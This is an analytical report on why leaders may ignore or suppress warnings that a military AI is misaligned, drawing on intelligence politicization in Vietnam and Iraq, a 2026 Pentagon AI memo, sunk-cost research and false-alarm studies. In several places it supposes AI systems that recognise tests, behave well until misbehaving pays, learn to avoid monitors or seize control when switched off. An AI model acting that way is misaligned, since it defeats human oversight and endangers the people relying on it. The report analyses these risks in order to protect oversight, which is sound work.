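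Paul Pillar, who spent 28 years at the CIA, argues in *The Perils of Politicization* that most politicization happens without such interference. He thinks analysts learn what leaders want from speeches and meetings. They also know they can be sharply criticized, left out of meetings or fired for an unwelcome paper. Since most assessments are matters of degree and probability, slight pressure is often enough to tilt them. In August 1964, the Johnson administration wanted to announce that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers a second time in the Gulf of Tonkin. The intercepted messages were so ambiguous that a government historian later called the question an "analytic coin toss". The analysts reported an attack, and later research suggests there was none.

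Leaders can also skew assessments through the questions they ask. Suppose a minister asks every week how good the enemy's AI is, and never asks whether his own AI obeys instructions. He will end up with many reports on the first subject and none on the second, even if every report is accurate. He can also publish selectively, quoting a good test result in parliament and leaving out a bad one. His testers can hardly correct him in public, because they work for him.

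Pillar adds that managers ask tougher questions about drafts that will annoy a policymaker. The effect can build up quickly. In an invented example, if a test report has to pass five managers, each of whom approves 95% of welcome reports and 80% of unwelcome ones, about 77% of the welcome reports reach the minister but only 33% of the unwelcome ones. In a real office, each manager could probably defend every decision.

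### Why leaders want the agencies' support

Leaders can ignore assessments they dislike, so Rovner asks why any of them would risk trying to change one. He answers that leaders want intelligence agencies to support them in public. His *oversell model* requires both that the leader has publicly committed to a controversial policy and that a *critical constituency* opposes it. A critical constituency is a domestic group that could wreck the policy or end the leader's career, such as the voters, the legislature, a single-issue lobby or the leader's own party. The agencies hold secrets and have a reputation for objectivity, so their agreement helps persuade such a group, while a leak of their dissent would help the opposition.

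Rovner tests the model on three pairs of cases, including the American and British governments before the Iraq war. He finds that domestic politics explains politicization better than the organisation of agencies or the individuals involved do. Six cases are not many, but they include a useful contrast within the Johnson administration, which first ignored intelligence on Vietnam and only later manipulated it.

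In this model, an enemy matters indirectly, because war pushes leaders into public commitments and its costs create opposition. A leader whose country is united behind her has little reason to manipulate the assessments. She also has little reason to do so if the programme is secret, because she has promised nothing and can set aside an unwelcome test report. She has more reason to pressure the testers once she has told a sceptical parliament that the AI will win the war.

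In the SMU interview *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, Rovner says that politicization makes analysts present patchy evidence with unrealistic confidence, because a hedged estimate doesn't help win an argument. This would be especially damaging to a misalignment warning, which usually consists of a probability and some reasons. An office under pressure could report that a system "passed its tests" without mentioning that the system may have recognised them as tests.

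### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

In 1967 the Johnson administration was trying to persuade a doubtful public that the United States was winning in Vietnam. The military command in Saigon, under General William Westmoreland, put the enemy's strength at just under 300,000. According to the CIA's history, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, many of the agency's analysts thought the true figure was about 500,000. They disagreed mainly about the number of guerrillas and part-time militia, which the command put at 100,000 to 120,000 and CIA estimators thought was 250,000 to 300,000.

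The command had been predicting that enemy losses would soon exceed replacements, and suddenly adding 200,000 to its count of the enemy would have been hard to explain. In August Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, cabled that the command had been "projecting an image of success" and that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from a higher figure. He wanted to leave the militia out of the count. The CIA analyst George Allen recalled that Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the command's count, told him in July that he privately agreed with the 500,000 estimate but had to stay within 300,000.

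The CIA's director, Richard Helms, sent his assistant George Carver to Saigon in September to negotiate a figure. Carver cabled that the officers were stonewalling, "obviously under orders". According to Allen, Robert Komer, a presidential aide who ran the pacification programme, told Carver over dinner that the true number was beside the point. Carver then gave way, and the two sides agreed not to give a number for the militia.

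On 13 November the agencies published an estimate of at most 208,000 enemy troops and guerrillas. The previous year's estimate had been 285,000 to 305,000, so readers could easily conclude that the enemy had lost nearly 100,000 men. Much of the drop came from the new definition. The agencies acknowledged that the enemy's whole organisation was considerably larger, but they put this after the conclusions. A week later Westmoreland told the National Press Club that the enemy was certainly losing. At the end of January 1968, Communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive.

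Witnesses disagree about whether Helms ordered Carver to settle. Helms said in 1992 that he did not remember doing so, but that Carver already knew Helms wanted an agreed figure and did not care what it was. Carver always defended the compromise, arguing that the enemy's failure to follow up the Tet offensive showed it had lacked the numbers. The head of CIA analysis at the time thought the evidence for the higher count was "spongy". But Hawkins and his former superior later testified that the 300,000 limit had been artificial. The historian Edwin Moïse thinks the command distorted its estimates, although he also considers Tet an American military victory.

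It is less clear that the president believed the numbers. According to Moïse, Johnson seems to have known about matters that a television documentary implied the military had hidden from him. That would fit Rovner's model, in which the false figure is meant for the press and the public. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, doubted the command's claims so much that in April 1967 he asked the CIA for its own regular estimates. So at least one wartime leader sought out bad news. The national security adviser, Walt Rostow, instead requested a list of positive developments only. Helms sent it with a note protesting that it was not a true picture of the war, and Rostow removed the note before giving the list to Johnson.

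An AI developer or a ministry could reduce its count of misalignment incidents in the same way, by excluding attempts that did no damage or anything that happened in a test. Each exclusion might be reasonable, but a minister who saw the count fall from 30 to 10 could think the system had improved.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In October 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on war with Iraq, US intelligence agencies judged that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme. They had written this estimate in about three weeks, at Congress's request. American and British forces invaded the following March and found no stockpiles. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb later concluded that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments", as the Arms Control Association reported.

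The commission concluded that the agencies neither made nor changed any judgment because of political pressure, although the conventional wisdom that Saddam still had the weapons affected their work (Conclusion 26, reproduced by OnTheIssues). According to The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls*, the commission reported that the analysts "universally agreed" that pressure had not changed their judgments. In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee had also found no evidence of pressure.

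Pillar was the official who coordinated assessments on Iraq, and he thinks the inquiries asked the wrong question. In a 2006 public interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, he said that they had in effect asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms, and that the analysts unsurprisingly said no. He described subtler influences. Officials kept asking for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and drafts that suited the policy got through review more easily. The commission had noticed the uneven review but had not asked the managers why. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Pillar of Truth* (2006) highlights his claim that no policymaker asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war.

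Pillar has a stake in this account, because he shared responsibility for work that proved wrong. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Paul Pillar on Iraq* (2006) mocks him for suggesting that he could have corrected the administration if it had asked. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2005) supports him with the case of an analyst who had to leave his CIA unit after he pressed it to reassess its claims about chemical weapons. The commission called his treatment bad management. But he pressed for the reassessment after the invasion, so his treatment can't explain the 2002 estimate.

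Accounts also differ on how much the pressure changed the assessments. Pillar concedes that without it the judgments about weapons would not have been fundamentally different, only more careful in their wording and emphasis. He says the agencies never found anything close to an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and that officials created that impression by publicising scraps of raw intelligence. Rovner (2012) goes further and attributes the flawed weapons estimates to policy pressure. He was more cautious in his dissertation, where he noted that the CIA's language had become more ominous after 2001 without much new evidence, but also that UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, which forced analysts to guess from Saddam's past behaviour.

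Politicization made a threat look bigger in Iraq and smaller in Vietnam, and in both cases the distortion favoured the policy. A government that wants to use an AI would therefore probably prefer mild reports about that system, and it might also welcome alarming reports about the enemy's AI. Together these could do more harm than either alone. The mild reports would lower the leader's estimate of the risk of misalignment, and the alarming ones could raise the level of risk the leader would accept by making defeat look more likely.

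The Iraqi case may exaggerate how easily pressure changes an assessment, because most analysts already believed that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction and needed little encouragement to say so. AI testers who have read the incident reports of 2026 are unlikely to assume that a system is loyal. Leaders would probably have to press them more openly to get a reassuring conclusion, and the testers would be more likely to notice and resist.

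### The removals of 2025

In early 2025 President Trump claimed that Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua, and he used this claim to deport alleged members under a 1798 wartime law. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the US agencies' joint assessments, judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang's operations in the United States. An aide to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, asked for some rewriting, but the council's April assessment kept the conclusion. In May, soon after the assessment became public, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was working to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence.

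In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two months earlier the agency had produced a preliminary assessment that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, though Trump had said they obliterated it. Officials told reporters that Hegseth had lost confidence in Kruse but gave no further explanation.

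Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* places such dismissals in a wider pattern that includes revoking security clearances and reassigning teams of analysts. An opinion piece in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Israel Iran war exposes danger of Trump valuing loyalty over intelligence* (2025), calls this politicization of the process instead of the product. Stabile's *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (2026) criticises the CIA for retracting several finished analyses, including one on women in white supremacist violence that he considers strong. The Council on Foreign Relations, describing similar measures in government and education, says the administration believes it is removing "woke" dishonesty.

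The timing of the dismissals suggests that the officials were removed for their findings, but doesn't prove it. A government may properly remove officials whose work it considers poor or partisan, and the Iran assessment was early and expressed low confidence. It would help to know whether officials who produced equally shaky but welcome work kept their jobs. The effect on other analysts depends less on Gabbard's and Hegseth's motives, because anyone drafting an unwelcome paper this year knows what happened to Collins and Kruse.

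### The Pentagon's ranking of risks

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed a six-page memo setting out the AI strategy of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department since September 2025. In a paragraph headed "Speed Wins", he tells senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

He doesn't define "imperfect alignment". In a memo about AI, the phrase most naturally means that systems may not do what their users intend. However, the memo elsewhere uses "aligned" and "aligns" to mean consistent with government policy, so he could have meant that offices should not wait until they all agree. The choice of reading seems to make little practical difference, because the memo also targets the testing that would reveal a misaligned system.

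Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with contracting rules and the authorisations software needs to run on military networks. He wants officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. He said in a speech that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). The memo makes delivery within 30 days of public release a primary criterion for buying new models.

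The department reasons that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that commercial models improve so fast that forces using old ones will fall behind. It also expects to learn by using the systems, with small teams giving them to operators, collecting feedback within days and releasing updates faster than an enemy can adapt. On this view, a long test before deployment delays the experience that would improve the system.

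This is a good argument for faults that show up in use, such as a planning tool that miscalculates fuel. It is much weaker for a system that behaves well until it has something to gain by misbehaving. Such a system would do well in field trials, and the first failure to reveal the problem might be irreversible.

A reasoned acceptance threshold would vary by system, and officials would compare it with each system's test results. The memo sets no such threshold and applies the same ranking to office assistants for three million staff and to agents for planning campaigns and carrying out strikes. The ranking is probably right for an assistant that drafts emails, but nobody could know whether it is right for an agent that helps choose targets without testing that agent first.

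Hegseth's instruction to act as if at war raises a further problem if officials apply a wartime risk threshold in peacetime. In the earlier example, the threshold was about 5% in war but 0.5% in peace, so they would accept far more risk than they should. A defender could answer that forces built in peacetime decide who wins the next war, so the danger of defeat is already part of the choice. That is a fair point and could justify a threshold above 0.5%, but someone would have to estimate how far above. As written, the memo sets a ranking before the evidence on any given system is in, though a commander could still treat it as a default and refuse a system that failed badly.

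The memo tells testers what their superiors want, although it does not directly manipulate them by telling them to change their findings. The department's AI office must report every month on how quickly its main projects deploy, but the unclassified text requires no similar report on how often systems exceed their instructions. Anyone who refuses the office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. A tester who wants another month to study a strange result would expect to be treated as a blocker.

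### Who tests AI for the US government

The main civilian tester of frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. In 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it gained access to models through voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

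CAISI's staff have technical expertise and do not buy weapons, which gives them some distance from the Pentagon. But they work for a department that promotes American industry, and their head reports to officials who serve the president. The tasks that Commerce announced for CAISI in 2025 concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI is also to look for covert, malicious behaviour, but in adversaries' AI systems. That September it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. Lutnick announced that American AI "dominates". The evaluation may well be accurate, but it still illustrates Pillar's point about questions, because a government that looks for hidden misbehaviour mainly in foreign systems will find most of it there.

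The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has stronger protection. Congress created the post in 1983, and the director reports directly to the secretary and sends Congress an annual report. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive the law that requires operational testing of major weapons programmes before full production. But a commercial model that the department installs within 30 days may not count as such a programme. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office's staff from 94 to 46, saying this would remove redundant work and save more than $300 million a year.

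None of this shows that anyone has suppressed a misalignment warning. If pressure affects these offices, a leader will probably not notice, because the warnings will not reach her. Suppose she starts with a 10% estimate that an AI is misaligned, and her testers would write a warning 80% of the time if it is and 10% of the time if it is loyal. If every warning reached her, hearing nothing should lower her estimate to 2.4%. That is below the wartime threshold of 5%, so she would accept the AI. If only 33% of warnings got past the managers, as in the earlier example, hearing nothing should lower her estimate only to 7.8%, and she should refuse. Even if she had no wish to believe in the AI, she could wrongly accept it by assuming that her officials would have told her of any warning. A warning that did reach her should count as much as it would if none were stopped, because the managers in this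 example stop true and false warnings at the same rate.

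## Sunk costs and escalating commitment in war

So far this report has mostly considered warnings that reach the leader before she decides whether to accept the AI's help. But testers may find the worrying behaviour only after the army has used the system for six months. If she believes the warning then, she not only loses an opportunity, as she would have earlier, but also has to accept that she made a mistake and that money and perhaps lives went into it.

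A *sunk cost* is money, time or lives that nobody can get back. It stays the same whatever a leader does next, so it gives her no reason to keep or remove the AI. *Escalation of commitment* means putting more into a failing course because of what has already gone into it. A leader can also have good reasons to treat a late warning differently from an early one, since an army that has reorganised itself around an AI may be weaker without the AI than it was before adopting it.

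### Experiments on money already spent

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played the finance chief of a declining company. Some chose whether the consumer or industrial products division would get an extra $10 million, while the others read that someone else had chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money and the other had done the opposite. Finally, they split another $20 million between the two divisions.

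Students who had chosen a division that then failed gave it about $13 million on average, while those who had inherited the same failure gave it about $9.4 million. When the division had succeeded, it made little difference who had chosen it. Staw concluded that people invest more to justify their first decision. A struggling division may need more money, so giving it $13 million isn't clearly wrong. The evidence of bias is that students looking at the same figures gave over $3 million more, on average, if they had made the original choice.

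In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) studied the effect of past spending itself. They asked students whether a company should spend its last research funds on a plane that radar can't detect when a competitor had just started selling a faster and cheaper one. The table shows how many students would spend the money.

| | Project 90% finished | Project not started |
|---|---|---|
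| The student is the company's president | 85% | 17% |
| The student judges someone else's company | 64% | 5% |

Other students estimated the plane's chance of financial success. The average was 41% if the company had already invested millions and 34% if it had not. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether higher estimates led people to continue or people raised their estimates after deciding to continue. Either way, seven points is small compared with the rise from 17% to 85% in the share who continued, so most of those who continued probably had reasons other than optimism. If leaders resemble these students, sunk costs will do more to make them keep an AI they know to be doubtful than to make them think it safer.

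Arkes and Blumer think people mainly want to avoid looking wasteful. They asked 89 students to imagine having two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and having to throw one away. Two students chose to eat the cheaper dinner, 21 chose the more expensive one, and 66 had no preference. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* retested three studies from Arkes's later work on the same motive and reproduced two.

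Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Students were asked to imagine they had paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another that they expected to enjoy more, and 33 of 61 chose the $100 trip. But 44 of 86 did the same when a radio station was paying, so they may have taken the higher price as a sign of quality. In a field study with real money, Arkes and Blumer gave discounts to randomly chosen buyers of season tickets at a university theatre. Those who paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets for the first five plays, against 3.3 for those with discounts, but the difference had disappeared by the second half of the season.

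### How well the findings hold up

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) repeated Staw's experiment with 365 Polish speakers and found no escalation. Participants gave more money to the division that was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. Staw had asked his students to justify their first choice in writing, but the researchers left this step out because they thought it would confuse the result. A leader who adopts an AI in wartime has to defend the choice, often in public, so Staw's version may be closer to her position.

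Other studies of escalation have had mixed results. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, found no escalation even among people responsible for a failure, while *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in the economics experiment *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, found that participants reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves, as a leader who adopted a failing system would have.

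In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had participants earn a lottery ticket by completing a task, then offered to swap it for a better one for free. Even so, 23% kept the worse ticket. The general tendency to overvalue what one owns explained only about a third of this.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues gives the theory more support than the recent replications do. Across the pooled studies, people escalated more when they had sunk costs, felt responsible for the first decision, had their self-image at stake or were confident in their own ability. They escalated less when they had information about other uses for the money. Journals tend to publish positive results, so the pooled effects may be too large. Sunk costs and responsibility probably affect some people, but not reliably enough to predict what a particular leader will do.

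### The dead as a reason to continue

In war, sunk costs include lives, and leaders often argue that stopping would waste them. The political scientists William Boettcher and Michael Cobb tested this argument in survey experiments on the Iraq war, published in 2009. Some respondents read that the mission should be finished so that the soldiers already killed would not have died in vain. The argument increased support for the war among people who thought the United States had been right to invade, and reduced it among those who thought it should have stayed out.

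The same deaths were therefore a reason to continue for one group and a reason to stop for the other. A cabinet that had lost soldiers while relying on an AI might divide in a similar way, with the ministers who had wanted the system becoming more determined to keep it. However, the experiments asked members of the public, not leaders, for their opinions about a war, and did not ask them to assess a warning.

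### George Ball's warnings on Vietnam

George Ball, the second-ranking official in the State Department, warned against the Vietnam War before and after the United States began sending combat troops. In October 1964 he wrote a memo of more than 60 pages questioning the assumptions behind American policy. He gave it to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, but did not persuade them. President Johnson apparently saw it only early in 1965, shortly before the sustained bombing of North Vietnam began and the first Marine battalions landed.

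By July the military command wanted to more than double the American force. On 1 July Ball sent Johnson another memo, proposing that he limit the commitment and look for a settlement. Ball predicted that heavy casualties would start "a well-nigh irreversible process", because the United States could not then stop without humiliation. He thought humiliation was the more likely result however much the country sacrificed. Bundy passed the memo on with a note suggesting that Johnson would want to "listen hard to George Ball and then reject his proposal".

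On 21 July 1965 Johnson let George Ball make his case against escalating the war in Vietnam to the assembled advisers, and questioned him at length. He asked whether other countries would call the United States a paper tiger if it broke the word of three presidents. Ball answered that it would be worse for the strongest power on earth to fail against a handful of guerrillas. The others disagreed, and a week later Johnson announced that American forces would rise from 75,000 to 125,000, with more to follow. More than 58,000 Americans died in the war.

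Ball had predicted escalation of commitment, but Johnson's rejection of his advice in 1965 is not a clear example of it. The United States had lost fewer than 1,500 lives by then, and Johnson had been gloomy about the war long before most of those deaths. In May 1964 he told Bundy that he did not think Vietnam was "worth fighting for" but did not see how to get out. In March 1965 he told Senator Richard Russell that there was no daylight in Vietnam. He seems to have believed much of Ball's warning and gone ahead anyway.

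### Other reasons to fight on

Reputation is one explanation for Johnson's choice. In March 1965 John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, attributed 70% of the American aim to avoiding a humiliating defeat and 10% to giving the South Vietnamese a better life. A government that thinks its other allies will judge it by this war is considering future harm, even if it overestimates that harm. Persistence may also earn trust among individuals. In experiments with almost 3,900 participants, observers entrusted 29% more money to people who had stuck with a failing course, and those people were in fact more trustworthy.

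Leaders may also fear punishment at home. In 1964, Johnson asked Russell whether Congress would impeach a president who withdrew from Vietnam. The political scientist Hein Goemans argues that some rulers expect exile, prison or death after a small defeat as much as after a large one. Such a ruler has little to lose by fighting on. If settling means certain removal and fighting offers a 20% chance of victory, he may keep fighting even when settling would be far better for his country. Political scientists call this "gambling for resurrection".

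The same gamble could lead him to accept a suspect AI, even if he fully believed the warning. If defeat would mean his death, it is about as bad for him as an AI takeover, and in the earlier table a leader with that view accepted up to a 56% risk of misalignment. But the decision would be terrible for his citizens, most of whom would survive a defeat.

Finally, the hope may be reasonable. Arkes and Blumer acknowledge that continuing to wait for a bus makes it likelier that the bus will come. A war can also be worth continuing if most of the losses are in the past and victory is close. In May 1940, some British ministers wanted to explore peace terms after the German breakthrough in France. Britain fought on from a very poor position and ended up on the winning side.

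Each of these factors can lead to the same decision as a sunk cost. To tell whether sunk costs influenced a leader, a historian would need to know whether the leader would have chosen differently if past losses had been smaller but the prospects had been the same, and the archives can rarely show that.

### Dependence on the AI and sunk costs

In the wartime example, the leader should accept the AI if the probability of misalignment is below about 5%. Suppose she adopts it, and the army dismantles its older air defences to free crews and money. Removing the AI now would raise the chance of defeat to 0.8, instead of the 0.6 she faced before adopting it. The threshold becomes:

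(0.8 − 0.1) / (10 − 0.1) = 0.7 / 9.9, or about 7%

If a new test puts the probability of misalignment at 6%, the leader should keep a system that she should have refused at the start, because the consequences of removing it have changed. She would not be committing the sunk cost fallacy, though an adviser might accuse her of it.

Money already spent and lives already lost, together called S, don't change the threshold. The total expected loss is S + pC + (1 − p)rD if she keeps the AI and S + qD if she removes it, so S cancels out however large it is. If the test had put the probability at 9%, she should remove the AI even if 3,000 soldiers had died defending the data centre that runs it.

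Dependence can also be temporary. If the army could rebuild its old defences in a year, the threshold would go back to 5% when it finished. A leader with a 6% estimate should then start rebuilding at once, keep the AI until the work is done, and then remove it unless new evidence has lowered the estimate.

A late warning can also justifiably have less effect because removing the AI may no longer work. Suppose a misaligned AI that already runs the army's networks would take control half the time if the leader tried to switch it off. The threshold for removal then rises to about 13%, because removal leaves the country weaker and prevents only half of the takeovers. The difficulty of removing the system is a good reason to test it before adopting it, but does not make it more trustworthy.

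Her advisers could find out which reason she is acting on by asking whether she would install the AI today, with the army as it now stands, if an ally had borne all the past spending and deaths. Dependence would still be a reason to say yes, because the old defences would still be gone, but the spending and deaths would no longer be one.

Suppliers can exploit both sunk costs and real dependence. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get more plants under construction before opponents noticed, believing that nobody would stop the work once it had begun. An AI supplier could similarly press an army to scrap its old systems quickly, leaving it dependent on the AI. The leader would be right to consider that dependence when a warning came, so she also needs to count it against the AI when she first decides whether to adopt it.

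### Warnings about a leader's own choice

Being responsible for adopting the AI could also bias how a leader reads the evidence. Accepting a warning that the system may be dangerous would mean accepting that she may have been wrong to choose it, perhaps over the objections of the same adviser who is now warning her. She could defend her decision by treating each incident as a separate fault that the supplier has since fixed.

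Suppose the leader adopted the AI when she put the probability of misalignment at 3%, and a new result is four times likelier if the AI is misaligned. An unbiased leader would raise her estimate to 11% and remove it. If she gives the result half its proper weight, on the logarithmic scale used earlier, she raises her estimate only to 5.8%. She would have refused the AI at that estimate under the original threshold of 5%, but the threshold is now 7%, so she keeps it. Her dependence on the AI is real, and it also makes it easier for a moderate bias to change her decision.

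Some of her confidence could be legitimate. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues argued in 2009 that people in experiments like Staw's stay with their choice because they preferred it from the start, not because they need to justify it. A leader who studied the AI carefully before adopting it may know things in its favour that a newcomer doesn't. She would still be biased if she gave the new result less weight than she would have before she signed the order.

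Someone who did not adopt the system might read the warning more fairly. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this idea in a working organisation and found conditional support for having different people responsible for the first decision and later ones. But Olivola (2018) found in eight experiments with 6,076 participants that people also respond to other people's sunk costs, for instance by continuing to eat a bland cake because someone else had gone to the trouble of making it. A new prime minister could likewise be reluctant to give up an AI for which soldiers had died under her predecessor, even if she had opposed it herself.

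## Why accurate warners are not believed

A leader may disbelieve a correct warning even if she did not choose the AI and her officials pass every warning on to her. She hears many warnings, most of which prove wrong, and she often has to judge them by the people who bring them.

### Signals, noise and hindsight

In December 1941 Japan surprised the United States at Pearl Harbor, although American codebreakers could read its secret diplomatic messages. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, distinguished *signals*, evidence that points to a particular danger, from *noise*, evidence that is irrelevant or points elsewhere. RAND, where she worked, summarizes her explanation in *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) as a failure to see the signals amid the noise. American officials also had reports suggesting that Japan would attack Malaya, the Philippines or Siberia, and the army in Hawaii was mainly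 guarding against sabotage.

A signal can also be hard to interpret once someone has noticed it. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Japanese carriers stopped using their radios. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) argues that this silence was highly informative but that the Americans misread it. The carriers had gone quiet before when they were in home waters, so naval intelligence assumed they were there again. When an AI stops setting off its monitors, the change is similarly ambiguous, because the AI may have stopped misbehaving or may have learned to avoid detection.

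People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how clear the warning was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told that a particular outcome had occurred thought the account made that outcome more likely than people who weren't told. Readers of Pearl Harbor histories are affected in the same way, because they know which of the thousands of messages to look at.

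The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that better organisation can't prevent all intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous and the usual remedies create new problems. Analysts who always report the worst case, for example, raise so many alarms that leaders stop listening. Betts blames major failures mainly on leaders, who "often hear but dismiss correct estimates". The CIA's review of his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, agrees that a "zero defects" standard is unrealistic.

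If Betts is right that some intelligence failures are unavoidable, a leader who dismissed a true warning was not necessarily biased. To tell whether she was, we would also need to know how many equally convincing false warnings she had dismissed, and historians seldom write about those.

### Alarms that are usually false

Suppose 1% of the AI systems offered to armies are misaligned. A test catches 80% of the misaligned ones and wrongly flags 8% of the loyal ones. For 10,000 systems, the results would be:

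| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Loyal | 792 | 9,108 | 9,900 |
| All systems | 872 | 9,128 | 10,000 |

Of the 872 alarms, 792 are false, or about ten in eleven. A minister who knew only this might well stop reading the test's results. But an alarm still raises the probability of misalignment from 1% to 9.2% (80/872), which is above the wartime threshold of about 5%.

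The leader should therefore refuse every system the test flags, although most of them are loyal. If defeat does 1 unit of harm and AI takeover does 10, as assumed earlier for wartime, accepting all 872 flagged systems would do about 879 units of harm on average, and refusing them would do about 523. Blum and Paté-Cornell argue similarly that the different attacks possible before Pearl Harbor had fairly low probabilities, but the consequences were so serious that even a low probability estimate could have been valuable to decision-makers.

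If an adviser says "this system is probably loyal, and you should refuse it," a cabinet may hear the first half as a retraction of the second. If she exaggerates the probability that the system is disloyal to get attention, she will look even less reliable if it turns out to be loyal.

### The cry-wolf effect

The *cry-wolf effect* is the tendency to respond less to warnings after earlier ones proved false. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in the laboratory by telling people to expect an electric shock, cancelling the shock, and then threatening them again. They showed weaker bodily signs of fear the second time. This doesn't show that they believed the second warning less, though, and a calmer person might even judge it better.

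In 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested how false alarms affect decisions. Participants used overnight temperature forecasts and a computer's advice to decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Treatment cost money, but participants faced a large penalty if untreated roads froze. People whose advice contained more false alarms trusted it less, followed it less often and made worse decisions, though a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Giving people the probability of freezing improved their decisions, which suggests that an adviser should give a leader the probability as well as a recommendation.

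Tornado studies have reached different conclusions about how much false alarms matter outside the laboratory. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of recent false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. In 2015, Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, although their impressions of the local false alarm rate did not match the real one.

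JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to shelter. Lim's team relied on what people said they did, whereas Simmons and Sutter counted deaths. But deaths also depend on housing, the time of day and other factors that a statistical model may miss. False alarms probably do some harm, but much less than the fable suggests.

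Some loss of trust is also reasonable. In the example above, ten alarms in a row would all be false 38% of the time, so such a run should not be surprising. Suppose the leader was initially 90% sure that the test worked as described, and thought that if it didn't, it would flag 8% of systems whether they were loyal or misaligned. After ten false alarms, she should be about 79% sure that it works. An eleventh alarm would then put the probability of misalignment at 7.6% instead of 9.2%, and she should still refuse the system. Ignoring that alarm completely would take far more distrust than the first ten justify.

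A leader may be wrong about which alarms were false. A town knows by morning whether a tornado came, but an AI that has worked well for six months after an alarm may be loyal or may be waiting for a better opportunity. If she decided not to use the system, she will never learn whether the alarm was correct. So she could lose trust in a good test because its correct alarms looked false.

Testers who want to protect their reputation might require stronger evidence before raising an alarm. Suppose a stricter test wrongly flags only 1% of loyal systems, but catches only 40% of misaligned ones. Its alarms are right 29% of the time, about three times as often as before, so the testers would probably have a better reputation. But a leader who follows the stricter test will have a slightly higher total expected loss across the 10,000 systems, about 1,664 units instead of 1,634, because the test misses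 40 more misaligned systems.

### Who brings the warning

People who can't check a warning have to judge the person giving it, and rank is the easiest thing to see. In experiments published in 2012, Leigh Tost and colleagues found that people who felt powerful discounted advice from experts and novices alike, while people who felt less powerful listened more to experts than to novices. A head of government is likely to feel powerful, although she may feel less so when losing a war.

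People also discount warners who seem self-interested. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster and colleagues had students read arguments from a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for tougher ones, against his own interest. The students' reasoning was sensible, since a criminal would ask for weaker courts whether or not they were a good idea.

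Past errors can also be a good reason for doubt if the same people are using the same methods. But a leader can extend that doubt too far, for example by distrusting a new testing team because an old one was wrong about a different system.

### Israel in October 1973

In 1973 Israel's military intelligence directorate, under General Eli Zeira, relied on the theory that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this theory "the conception". It was based on good information, some of it from Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian insider who worked for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. But President Anwar Sadat had decided in late 1972 to fight a limited war without waiting for the weapons.

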